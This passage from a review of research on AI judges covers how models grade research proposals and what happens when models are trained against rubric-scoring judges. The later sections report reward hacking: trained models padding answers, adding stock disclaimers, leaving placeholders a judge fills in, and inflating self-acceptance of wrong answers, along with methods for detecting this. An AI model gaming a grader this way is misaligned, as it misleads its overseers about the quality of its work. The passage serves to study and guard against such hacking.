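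Moving the approval threshold can still be worthwhile if it was badly set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.1 under the strict prompt, rather than 60.2, on a measure that gives sound and unsound proposals equal weight. Its $d$ fell from about 1.3 to 1.0, so it had not become better at telling them apart, and the score rose because it stopped approving nearly everything. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. False approvals are tolerable for a team that can run a test overnight, but not for one planning a clinical trial.

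The standard prompt may have encouraged leniency. It described a "low" proposal as one with a vague hypothesis, missing controls or fundamental flaws, and a "high" one as rigorous and controlled. Many real plans fall between these descriptions. Ho and colleagues suggest that some models read "high" as meaning only "not fundamentally flawed". Both descriptions mention "scientific contribution", which could lead a judge to give credit for an important topic when the question is whether the experiment works.

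Other explanations for the leniency had little support. Larger models were not stricter, and in one family the share of unsound proposals rejected fell from 31.0% to 19.2% as model size grew from 2 billion to 35 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions, which might make them too agreeable, made almost no difference. The models also do not seem to have simply memorised well-known papers, since false approvals were about as common among 2026 submissions, which were too recent for most of the models tested on them to have seen. ScholarEval, a system that looks up earlier research before scoring an idea, still approved about two-thirds of the unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

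A crude comparison suggests that the average model adds little. A rule based only on a proposal's length approved 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the unsound ones. This gap is wider than the average model's, partly because the rule's threshold was better placed. On the measure $d$, the average model scores higher, at 0.75 compared with about 0.55 for the rule. Ho and colleagues set the rule's cutoff using the same proposals, which slightly inflates its results.

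### Experts reading the same plans

The original reviewers had read whole papers, so a low soundness score might reflect disappointing results or careless execution, which no judge could find in a plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to label 327 of the proposals as sound or unsound from the hypothesis and planned experiments alone. On average, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labelled unsound, compared with 65.3% of those that were unsound by the reviewers' scores for the same 327. The reviewers' access to the results therefore does not explain the models' leniency.

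The objection is stronger for the sound proposals. Ho and colleagues' percentages imply that the experts agreed with the reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals. The experts approved only 17 of the 208 that the reviewers had scored as unsound, but rejected 50 of the 119 scored as sound. Copying out the plans may have lost details that made the experiments convincing, or good results may have made the reviewers more lenient about the design. Some of the "false rejections" under the strict prompt could therefore be reasonable verdicts on what the judge was given. However, under that prompt the judge also rejected 61.3% of the sound papers that the conference had selected for special presentation, only slightly below the 63.8% for all sound papers.

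The same counts allow a rough comparison between people and models. With the reviewers' scores as the standard, the experts approved 58% of sound proposals and 8% of unsound ones, which gives a $d$ of about 1.6. For the same proposals under the standard prompt, $d$ is about 0.6 for the average model and 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best models may therefore separate good plans from bad ones almost as well as an expert, and go wrong mainly by approving too readily. The comparison is uncertain because only one expert judged each proposal and some experts may have recognised a published paper, but it suggests that at least part of the problem is that the models' threshold for approval is too low.

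Other evidence suggests that experts can sense which ideas would work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents anticipate later human research. Experts who did not know the source of each idea compared AI proposals that resembled no later paper with human papers that no AI proposal had anticipated. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. However, the human papers described finished work, so the researchers had already had a chance to drop whatever failed.

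### How far judges agree

Experts agree much less when they have to judge which of several reasonable proposals is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a language model write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, drawn from a group of ten with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Before they talked to one another, the preferences inferred from one researcher's scores matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce.

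The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% for judgments in which the researcher had reported strong confidence, but stayed near chance for the rest. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals that remained. A more direct check, using only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

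AI judges had to predict the confident researcher's preference in each pair. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the weakest model scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance and the other models were not. Reasoning for longer raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, but most of the other models gained little or nothing from it.

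Two of the models that performed at chance level, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so general ability does not seem to ensure this kind of judgment. However, Baig and colleagues caution that 92 pairs are too few to say much about how the models compare.

The benchmark measures soundness only indirectly, through its researchers' overall scores for quality. Nobody ran the experiments, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and asked about web search. The schedule gave each researcher about six minutes per proposal, followed by about four minutes of discussion. The objection is fair if the benchmark is treated as a test of expert judgment, but weaker if it is treated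 as a model of real grading, since a busy reviewer may not spend much longer on a short proposal.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similarly weak agreement on a much larger scale. The researchers asked scientists who had written recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. The 6,749 who took part returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Three AI judges then scored the hypotheses with the same rubric. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, so the AI scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. The judges tended to put everything in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme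 scores increased the spread by only a third of a point on a nine-point scale.

Some studies report much better agreement. In *LigBench* (2026), AI researchers with doctoral-level training compared 100 random pairs of research ideas, and the AI judge's choices showed "strong consistency" with theirs, including on soundness. One idea was probably clearly better than the other more often in these pairs than in those in *TASTE*, where every proposal came from the same AI system. *Before the Action* (2026) used 1,500 expert comparisons to rank AI models by the hypotheses they wrote. An AI judge's ranking correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.97 in financial analysis, but only 0.53 in biomedicine.

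Graders can agree closely about which system is better even if they often disagree about individual proposals. A judge with only a 60% chance of favouring the better system in each comparison has about a 97% chance of favouring it in most of 100 independent comparisons. A benchmark can therefore rank systems reliably using a judge whose verdict on any one proposal is not much better than a guess. This averaging does not help a researcher deciding whether to run one experiment.

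### A rated probability is an opinion

Bao and colleagues improved on the prompted judges by training a model with 14 billion parameters on the scientists' ratings. The versions for biology and social science correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more probable 67% of the time, while the best prompted judges were right 55% of the time. When two reviewers of the same conference papers each preferred one paper to another, their preferences matched 61% of the time. The trained model's rate is higher, but the two are only loosely comparable, because the reviewers were judging finished papers from many conferences and had not been trained to predict each other's preferences.

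Scientists can rate a hypothesis as probable without testing it, so a model trained to predict their ratings learns what scientists find believable. Before CAST, many cardiologists would have given a high probability to the claim that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths. A model trained on their ratings would have agreed, and would have seemed very accurate until the trial's results contradicted them. Such a model could still help predict which ideas a field will take up, but it would add nothing to the scientists' own judgement of whether an untested mechanism is real.

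The scientists in this survey were also unusual judges, because each had already written a paper about the puzzle. They knew the evidence better than any outsider, but they had their own explanation to compare with the AI's. They rated AI hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and feasible, but less novel. This may be partly justified, since a scientist's own explanation had presumably survived an experiment, which would make a similar one more likely to be true. It probably also reflects a preference for familiar ideas, and the ratings can't separate the two. The scientists' willingness to adopt an idea depended more on its rated probability than on its novelty or feasibility, so any bias in the probability ratings would also affect which ideas they pursued.

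### Preferring polished plans

An AI judge can also favour a particular writing style. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested this with eight projects in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a study led from the University of Tokyo's Kavli IPMU research institute. For every project, one graduate student or postdoctoral researcher and three AI assistants each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on each of the rubric's four aspects, without being told who had written them.

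The human reviewers gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 and the human plans 3.52. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans 4.47 and the human plans 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 4.41 and 3.47. The table shows how many points higher each reviewer scored the AI plans on each aspect, with a minus sign where the human plans scored higher.

| Aspect of the rubric | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
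|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clarity and structure | 0.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Suitability of methods | −0.26 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Resources and tools | 0.17 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.07 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The AI reviewers' preference for AI plans was strongest on clarity and resources, where a plan can earn points for neat phases and a full list of tools. It was about half as strong on the suitability of methods, the aspect closest to soundness, where human reviewers slightly preferred the human plans. Both AI reviewers gave their highest average scores to plans by ChatGPT, so they were not simply favouring their own makers' products. Both also correctly identified every plan as written by a human or an AI, citing features such as a uniform five-phase structure, polished and impersonal prose, and a standard risk-management step. Scoring the plans before guessing their authors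 did not remove the preference.

Liu and colleagues call this a bias in favour of AI writing and warn that it could disadvantage human applicants. That is the most likely explanation, but the study can't prove it, because nobody carried out the plans and the AI reviewers may have been rewarding real completeness. Some of the human plans were thin. The human reviewers also disagreed with one another, and they preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects even though the averages were equal. With only eight human plans, the size of the preference is uncertain. Still, the AI reviewers gave nearly every AI plan a near-perfect mark for clarity, so those marks can't help anyone choose between the AI plans.

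The models in *TASTE* gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which also had little to do with the research. Like the researchers, they had been instructed not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues hid the question. Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on the other 74 pairs, so its weak overall result came largely from those 18. Reversing the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When given examples of past preferences, the models often learned shortcuts, such as relying on which techniques a particular researcher liked.

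A rubric that gives credit for addressing the stated goal could worsen a judge's tendency to overvalue responsiveness. A proposal that repeats the terms of the question and offers a cause for each part of it will look responsive, and the judge may not check whether the experiment could distinguish those causes from others.

### Flaws that graders catch and flaws they miss

Researchers can find out more precisely what a judge notices by planting a flaw in a sound proposal. Ho and colleagues took 100 proposals with high soundness scores and replaced their datasets and measurements with ones from an unrelated field, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. GPT-5.4 had approved 77.0% of the originals but approved only 1.0% of the altered versions. The model therefore took the experiments into account and could detect when they had nothing to do with the hypothesis. Ho and colleagues tried only this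 one severe flaw on this one model, so the test does not show how subtle a flaw it can detect.

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted a wider range of defects. They took six real applications to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, and devised 42 ways of damaging them. The defects affected funding, timeline, the team's competence, clarity, impact or alignment, meaning how well a proposal's resources, expertise and aims fit together. An AI reviewer then commented on each damaged version, and three other models decided whether its comments criticised the planted defect.

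The AI reviewer readily found alignment problems but missed most clarity defects. Thorne and colleagues based the clarity category on comments from four experienced grant reviewers, and it covers weak framing, insufficient evidence and a lack of academic rigour as well as unclear prose. One of the reviewers' complaints was that a proposal implied it was new without explaining how it differed from earlier work. A mechanism without supporting evidence would fall into this category, although the study did not specifically plant one.

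The AI model caught more defects when it reviewed a proposal section by section than when it read the whole proposal at once. Having the same model review each proposal in five roles, including a "Methodological Sceptic", took more computation but did no better than a single reading. Human evaluators considered most of the AI's comments valid but found that they tended to focus on compliance with the rules. Because the applications were confidential, the team could use only a small model that ran on one local machine, so a leading model would probably catch more. All six applications came from one computer science department.

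In both studies, the judges were best at spotting parts of a proposal that contradict each other. A reader can find these contradictions just by comparing two passages. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to know what ought to be there. In the written justifications that Ho and colleagues collected, models sometimes noticed an omission and then approved the plan anyway.

One of those plans proposed to train a speech-processing system on both sound and video, but to run it on only one of them. The hypothesis was that the system would perform better than one trained on a single source and need less computation than one that used both. The plan listed measurements of speech quality, recognition errors and speaker detection, but not of computation, so half of the hypothesis would have gone untested. GPT-5.4 called this omission important but still rated the plan as highly sound,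 having praised its baselines and standard datasets. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the missing measurements might be implicitly covered. The reviewers had given the paper a low soundness score, mainly because of unfair comparisons and missing analyses.

Ho and colleagues suspect that familiar strengths outweigh gaps that a model has already identified. They base this on a few examples, but an additive rubric would have the same effect by design. A plan that earns full marks for its datasets and baselines can still score well after losing a point for failing to test its central claim. When this happens, more careful reading would not be enough to correct the score, because the grader already knows about the omission.

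To judge whether an experiment could refute a mechanism, a grader also has to consider what the experiment would show if the mechanism were false. Bao and colleagues tested how 26 language models generate ideas and found that every one proposed null hypotheses (claims that one thing has no effect on another) less often than human scientists, who also rarely propose them. They attribute this to training data, since scientists publish far more positive findings than null ones. Nobody has shown that the same gap affects grading, but a model that rarely considers null hypotheses when generating ideas may also fail to consider them when grading an experiment.

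Models have done well at research tasks when they could see the results of their experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems in AI development. Each model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing power (the estimated advantage was 2.3 times, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). A model can therefore be good at designing experiments and learning from them even if similar models are poor at predicting which proposal an expert would prefer. Feedback may explain the difference, since a model that pursues a mistaken mechanism will soon get a result that doesn't fit it, while a model grading a proposal has no results to correct it.

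This evidence suggests that an AI judge would miss a flaw like the one in Proposal A of the catalyst example. A judge would probably have objected if the proposal had planned to measure the catalyst's colour, but measuring the reactor's output is sensible, and the proposal doesn't contradict itself. Its flaw is that it overlooks a rival explanation, since merged metal particles would produce the same decline. A grader has to think of that explanation without help from the text, then mark the plan down enough for the omission to outweigh its strengths.

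## What models learn when they are trained to raise a rubric score

When a judge overlooks a missing control in one proposal, the mistake affects only that proposal, but if developers train a model on the judge's scores, the same oversight can affect everything the model later writes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable under strong pressure to improve it. The model doesn't have to intend deception. If a disclaimer reliably earns a point, training will produce more disclaimers, whether or not readers need them.

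An AI judge's mistakes follow patterns, which a model can learn. The checker in the coding experiments described earlier made mistakes at set rates, so the model could do nothing to make them more frequent. This difference may explain why training with a checker that was wrong 30% of the time kept most of the benefit of training with an accurate one.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on school arithmetic problems, which have known answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%. It accepted 65% of its wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, $J$ in the earlier formula, shrank from 0.31 to 0.06. Judges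 from two other model families also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the inflation disappeared.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step. When the model could reason, it got about 84% of a related set of problems right before training, and after training its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by less than 9 percentage points. This gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be largest where most answers are wrong. Most untested mechanisms may well be wrong, because the odds that a causal chain is correct fall quickly as it gets longer.

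### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used stronger AI judges as the standard because open-ended questions rarely have a single answer to check against. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the rubric score.

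In each field they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference was a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used in the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields, but it costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

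This design let Mahmoud and colleagues separate two kinds of failure. If the training judge credits a criterion that the panel rejects for the same answer, the judge has probably made a mistake. If the panel's models prefer one answer with the rubric and the other without it, the rubric is probably missing something that matters.

### Counting false credits

To track the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the model had just learned to get credit for. They compared checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, 25 training steps apart, using 300 test questions in each field. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

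$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}(t)\,R_{i,k}(t)}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}(t)}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. $N_{i,k}(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $R_{i,k}(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 0.4.

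| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the weak-judge runs, the judge was giving most new credit for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. In medicine, the share of such credit also rose for two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points. The problem is therefore not limited to the smallest model, although all three are small by current standards.

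The rate can rise because a model is getting better at fooling its judge, but it would also rise if false credits stayed constant while real improvements became rarer, which was probably part of what happened. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, so the model did learn something from training with the weak judge. The panel's score then drifted down to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score continued to rise.

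Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

The smaller rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the AI judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, with 100 as a perfect match, the panel's models scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored about 75. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right, so some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only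 once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, found a similar pattern with newer Qwen3 models. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The training judge's errors were almost all in the model's favour. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information.

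### How an unsupported mechanism could earn credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's explanation and the panel's objections and wrote a sentence on why the judge had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types of mistake.

The following invented passage, from a proposal about the catalyst discussed earlier, could benefit from all three:

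> By-products of the reaction settle on the catalyst and block its active sites. Other groups have found carbon deposits on used catalysts of this kind. We will track the reactor's output for 200 hours and then measure the carbon on the catalyst. High temperatures can also damage catalysts.

| Type of mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Why a judge might credit it | What is missing |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
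| Accepting a partly met criterion | 36.0% | Names a rival explanation and gives an experiment to rule it out | The passage mentions heat | The experiment |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | States what result would refute the hypothesis | Finding no carbon would seem to refute it | Any such statement |
| Matching the topic loosely | 29.4% | Cites evidence that deposits reduce activity | The passage cites studies of deposits | Evidence that the deposits do any harm |

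A judge that made all three mistakes would credit the mechanism with a test, a possible refutation and supporting evidence, none of which it has. Stating the refuting result matters even though a chemist could work it out from the plan, because an author who hasn't committed to one can find almost no carbon and then argue that a very thin layer is enough to block the sites.

Partly met criteria were the largest group, even though the judge's instructions in the grading prompt were to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. The proportions hardly changed with the field, the stage of training or the judge, although the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are basic limitations of grading with rubrics, not blind spots of one model. That may be right, but the same two models described and sorted every case, which could have made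 the proportions look more alike than they were.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether judges credit responses for content they don't contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it the point.

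Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever each criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the two judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content rather than generic statements therefore lowered the credit rate by only 11 points for one judge and 25 for the other. Some of the answers may never have contained the required content, in which case the original credit was already a mistake. Fan and Yoon also trained a model with each judge. Both times the reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell, so using a somewhat better cheap judge didn't solve the problem.

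### Correct grading with an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward the worse answer if the rubric omits what makes it worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, counts neglect of unmeasured qualities as a distinct form of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this by comparing the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they did not.

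The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** |

These judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most patients would want the same, but the instruction probably made the reversal larger. The drop in overall quality was also larger in medicine than in science. By GPT-5.4's scores alone, it was about 1 point in medicine and 0.3 in science with the strong judge, and about 2.3 and 1.7 with the weak judge.

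The make-up of the rubrics may explain why this happened. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, in which they include checks that an answer contains no errors, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add unchanged to almost any medical answer.

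With weights like these, a decline in accuracy could barely lower the score. Presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the total, and the decline on absence criteria subtracted less than 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, its total would still have risen by about 9 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal and studies the weighted sum, which lets gains on some criteria outweigh losses on others. Missing criteria are a separate problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that a language model writing a rubric from a question alone may leave out something essential, so a poor answer can earn full marks.

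The trained model's answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more false claims (0.20). But the proportion of false claims had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the model made more mistakes mainly because it said more, and the rating scale for factual correctness counted mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlational. To show that the balance of criteria caused the decline, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on rubrics with different balances.

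They repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and found smaller effects, which they connect to the better balance of HealthBench's rubrics. That balance can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because the model had trained on the other rubrics and these judges never saw HealthBench's. More likely, the effects were smaller because the answers to these questions lengthened by a smaller factor, about 1.7. In the strong-judge run, HealthBench's own scores rose even though judges without a rubric rated the answers slightly worse overall. A benchmark made up mostly of presence criteria can reveal that a judge is careless, but it is poorly suited to finding what such criteria leave out.

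### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Having three leading models check every criterion is expensive, and sometimes no stronger judge is available. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs only the model in training. It compares what the model writes when given the rubric with what it would write without it.

At each checkpoint, the model receives 300 questions together with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is for the model when it sees the rubric, and how probable the same answer is when it sees only the question. The gap is the average difference:

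$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\ell(o_j \mid x_j) - \ell(o_j \mid x_j, C_j)\Big]$$

$o_j$ is an answer, $x_j$ is the question, $C_j$ is the rubric and $M$ is the number of answers. The function $\ell$ is the average logarithm of the probability of each token, which is a word or part of one. The gap is normally negative. A value of −0.2 would mean each token is typically about 18% less probable without the rubric, and a value near zero would mean the rubric makes little difference to what the model writes.

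Before training, the panel gave the medical model about 0.25 when the model saw only the questions and 0.75 when it also saw the rubrics. Useful training teaches the model to do without the rubrics what it can already do with them, so the gap between the two scores moves towards zero. If the model is learning to exploit its judge instead, the gap should stop closing.

This is roughly what happened. With the weak judges, the gap levelled off or widened partway through training, while with the strong judges it kept closing. Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, but any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly. The timing is better evidence. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

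Stopping training when the gap was smallest had a modest practical benefit. Across the three sizes of model trained with the weak medical judge, it would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below if training had stopped when the training judge's score was highest.

The measure also can't detect when the rubric omits something important, because it only shows how well the model has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained one.

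### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which quirks a judge has or when the model began to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding known quirks to the scoring. Its system, CHERRL, scores each answer with an ordinary AI judge and adds a bonus of 0.5 if another judge finds a chosen feature. The feature could be particular words, warm phrases, praise for the answer itself, or a rigid format. CHERRL records the ordinary score separately, so the researchers can see when the model starts to collect bonuses instead of improving.

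Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on medical questions and again on instruction-following tasks. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. To explain why it began much earlier in some runs than in others, they looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking had started. They divided the odds that a good answer had the feature by the odds that a poor answer did. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers.

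| Training tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Medical questions | Warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

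On both sets of tasks, hacking began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces the feature along with the good work it accompanies, which gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. Six runs of one small model are not many, but the pattern held when the researchers made the bonus smaller or larger.

The hacking then seemed to spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format spread much more slowly. Training on medical questions with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

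A judge's bias toward detailed mechanisms would probably be easy to exploit, because good proposals often contain detailed causal accounts and language models write them readily. These results suggest that if a judge gave extra credit for causal detail whether or not anything supported it, a model would discover this early and exploit it heavily. This prediction is untested, because nobody seems to have deliberately given a judge this bias.

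Wang and colleagues also tried to detect hacking from the training records alone. Monitors that examined each checkpoint separately missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones found all six and was off by 20 training steps on average. A single answer can look reasonable, and the habit becomes obvious only over time. A reviewer who receives one proposal from a finished model has no earlier versions to compare it with.

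### From medical answers to research proposals

Most of this evidence comes from answers to medical and science questions, so applying it to research proposals is an inference. Proposals are probably more vulnerable than these answers, because a rubric can't require the right fact about an untested mechanism. A false mechanism can therefore earn the point as easily as a true one. In the medical rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, about half the weight was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. These are presence criteria, but a model has to state the right fact to meet them.

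Extra claims may also do more harm in a proposal than in a medical answer. A long medical answer may still be useful despite one false remark, but each claim added to a causal chain makes the whole mechanism less likely to be true.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) reports reward hacking in a model trained to write research ideas. The model was given a question drawn from a published paper and rewarded if an AI judge decided that its idea matched the paper's abstract. The judge's task was similar to rubric grading, though not the same. The model learned to write ideas that were too long, too vague, or full of irrelevant detail. It also began to leave placeholders where the idea should have been. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning and then rewarded the model because this filled-in version matched. On 177 examples labelled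 by experts, about 15% of the ideas that an early version of the judge accepted were not real matches.

The grader used by Goel and colleagues also saw a reference solution, so it could have filled gaps in the same way, although there is no evidence that it did. Their medical plans show a similar reversal, since Claude-4-Sonnet's rubric scores and its direct comparisons favoured different models. Human experts preferred the trained model's machine-learning plans, which suggests that training improved those plans, but Goel and colleagues had stopped training early, before the worst effects were likely to appear.

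Their 750-word limit also prevents the growth in length that accompanied the decline in the medical answers. But a model can still replace a sentence about a control with another step in the mechanism, and it will learn to do so if the judge rewards the extra step more.

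## Ways of scoring that withhold credit from untested mechanisms

Whether a model gains by replacing a control with another causal step depends partly on how the score combines the criteria. In a weighted sum, points from easy criteria can make up for missing a vital one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether this compensation explains why answers get worse during training, and whether combining the same criteria differently would help.

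The team trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a summed rubric and tracked two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and never used in training, for whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the advice to seek emergency care should not be buried in too many words.

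The team could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Anyone who writes a rubric for proposals could run the same audit with little effort by deleting the discriminating experiment from some good proposals, adding a causal step to others, and comparing the changes in score.

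### Criteria that have to hold together

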